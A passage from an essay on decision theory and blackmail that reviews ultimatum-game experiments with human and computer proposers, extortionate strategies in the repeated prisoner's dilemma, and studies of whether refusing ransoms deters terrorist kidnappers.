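In the mechanical blackmail, she refuses if w exceeds about 0.998, which means she wants to hurt the blackmailer about as much as she wants to keep her own money. With a $10,000 demand, $100,000 of damage and a $5,000 cost to the blackmailer, she refuses only if w exceeds 6. A flood can't be hurt, so she would buy sandbags however vengeful she was.

Vengefulness thus makes a victim readier to refuse opponents who have more to lose, who are often the ones a reputation for refusing would deter. It is a crude substitute for asking whether the threat depended on her policy, and it fails against someone who has a lot to lose but would have threatened her anyway, such as the reckless and sincere blackmailer. Vengefulness would work better if people were less angry with opponents who can't respond to them, and psychologists and economists have tested whether they are.

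### Offers from people and from computers

Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, where a player who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. Sally Blount reported in 1995 that people accept smaller shares when chance sets the split than when someone who benefits from the split chooses it.

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers. Each participant first met ten partners, then played one round with each of them and ten rounds with a computer, with $10 to divide in each round. The partners and the computer made the same ten offers: five of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. The participants accepted every even split. When they thought the offers came from people, they rejected about half of the $2 offers and 60 per cent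 of the $1 offers. They rejected significantly fewer of the same offers from the computer. Low offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, and participants with more of this activity rejected more low offers.

The offers that seemed to come from people came from a list the experimenters had drawn up, so the participants were angry with opponents who were as fixed as the computer. Their anger depended on who they thought had made the offer, and couldn't have depended on whether a refusal would change anything. Sanfey and colleagues had told the participants that no partner would learn how they had answered the others, so they had no reputation to protect.

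The size of the difference varies across later experiments. In *Money talks*, participants rejected 34 per cent of proposals from people and 18 per cent of those from computers. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* added a passive third player who also received a share, and responders accepted, on average, 52 per cent of offers from people and 53 per cent of those from the computer.

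The 2023 paper *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* helps distinguish vengeance from pride. Participants rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5 per cent when the proposer kept his share even if they refused. Someone humiliated by accepting a small share would refuse in both versions, so most of those who refused in the ordinary game apparently did so because it hurt the proposer. The paper presents this as evidence against the idea that emotions commit people to rejecting unfair offers whatever the effect. But a vengeful streak of the kind Schwarz describes fits the result well, since it gives a victim a reason to refuse only when refusing hurts somebody.

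None of these experiments measures how a blackmailer responds, because the experimenters were interested in the player who receives the offer. Refusing in the ultimatum game also costs no more than the small share on offer, whereas a blackmail victim who refuses may lose ten or a thousand times the demand. In *Money talks*, participants rejected 56 per cent of unfair proposals when the sum was small and 38 per cent when it was large. If anger weakens this quickly as people have more to lose, few may be vengeful enough to refuse a blackmailer who could ruin them.

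### Programs that extort

A repeated game comes closer to blackmail because one player can punish the other for refusing to cooperate. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let a player reward an opponent for cooperating while keeping most of the gains. The extortioner never makes an explicit threat, but the opponent gradually learns that every refusal to cooperate brings retaliation and that full cooperation is the most profitable response, even though the extortioner gains more from it.

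Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. The students didn't know their opponent was a program. In each round, two players who cooperated earned €0.30 each, two who defected earned €0.10 each, and a defector who faced a cooperator earned €0.50 while the cooperator earned nothing. Thirty students faced one of two extortionate programs, and the other 30 faced one of two generous programs that never earned more than their opponent in the long run.

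The more extortionate program never cooperated after the student had defected, and cooperated between 50 and 70 per cent of the time after the student had cooperated. A student who always cooperated could expect to earn about €0.19 a round, while the program earned about €0.37. If the student never cooperated, both would earn €0.10, so the student would lose about 9 cents a round and the program about 27 cents.

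Many students did something like this. They cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those playing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing a generous one. Each extortionate program earned more than its opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them.

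Hilbe and colleagues conclude that people fight back at their own expense when they feel exploited. But the programs couldn't learn from being punished, so the students who resisted lost money without changing how the programs played. Resisting would have made sense against a person who might give up extortion once it stopped paying, and as far as the students knew, they were playing such a person.

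Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether it matters if people know their opponent is a computer program. They assigned 256 students in China to eight groups of 32. Each group faced either the stronger extortionate program or the stronger generous one from the German experiment, for either 60 or 500 rounds. The researchers told half of the students that they were playing "a fixed computer program", and the others only that they had "a fixed opponent". The table shows which program earned more.

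| | Told it was a computer program | Told only that it was a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generous |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate | Generous |

Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they were playing a machine and had 500 rounds to learn how it behaved. Under those conditions, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, compared with 3 points for each player from mutual cooperation. Students facing the extortionate program cooperated in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. Cooperation fell over time when students played 500 rounds against the same program without knowing it was a machine.

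On average, people who know that an extortioner can't respond eventually yield to it, as all three decision theories recommend, but they take a long time to do so. People without that knowledge resist. The phrase "a fixed opponent" may not have helped, since students could have taken it to mean that they would play the same person throughout. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a person with a fixed strategy as they treat a computer. Many blackmailers are people with fixed strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how their victims would behave.

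Both experiments fixed the extortioner's behaviour in advance, so they can't show whether real extortioners respond to resistance. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, studied people who could choose to extort. Their subjects tried to get more than their opponents, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts only caused cooperation to break down. Resistance may fail to discourage an extortioner who cares about earning more than the victim. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion withstands punishment when the more competitive player earns a bonus.

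### Ransoms and kidnapping

Outside the laboratory, the best-studied blackmailers are terrorists who take hostages. Governments differ in how often they give in, so researchers can test whether kidnappers respond. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they had granted concessions, then used a statistical model to find points at which the rate of kidnappings changed. Successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

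These figures give a rough estimate of how many kidnappers are fixed. If concessions raise the number of kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent, then 53 to 61 per cent of the kidnappings would have happened anyway. By the threshold rule for a mixture of fixed and responsive blackmailers, refusing is the better policy only if a concession is more than 53 to 61 per cent as bad as the harm to the hostage. For the longer period, the threshold is 64 to 79 per cent. A government that weighed only the ransom against the hostage's life would often pay, but it might refuse if it also counted the attacks that the ransom would finance.

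The estimate is rough because the study doesn't compare a world where everyone pays with one where nobody does. A terrorist group's growing strength might also explain both why it wins more concessions and why it takes more hostages. Even if concessions do cause later kidnappings, the kidnappers may be learning from what governments have done, an effect that matters as much under CDT as under FDT. The figures therefore support refusing as a public policy more strongly than they support FDT's advice to a family that will never face another kidnapper.

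Brandt and colleagues also found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. These kidnappers seem to respond to what they can gain but not to what they might lose. Threatening to punish them may therefore deter them less than refusing to reward them.

Other experts doubt that refusal deters kidnappers. The Times of Israel reported that Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a conference in September 2014 that the evidence for deterrence was "meager and unconvincing". Jenkins thought the most effective way to reduce kidnapping was to destroy terrorist organisations. He said that states have other sound reasons for refusing, so a government can reject FDT's argument about prediction and still adopt the policy FDT recommends.

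*Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, explains why refusal might not deter kidnappers. Most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda. They usually make political demands first, such as the release of prisoners, and ask for money only as a second choice. The Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria and demanded no ransom until at least November 2013, many months after their capture. It reportedly asked for €100 million for one of them, the American journalist James Foley, and seemed to have little interest in being paid. A kidnapper who wants a hostage for propaganda is fixed in the sense that his choice to kidnap doesn't depend on whether a ransom will be paid, even if he responds to other incentives. A government that announces it will never pay gives him no reason not to kidnap the next traveller, though its refusal may still affect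 what happens to the hostage he already has.
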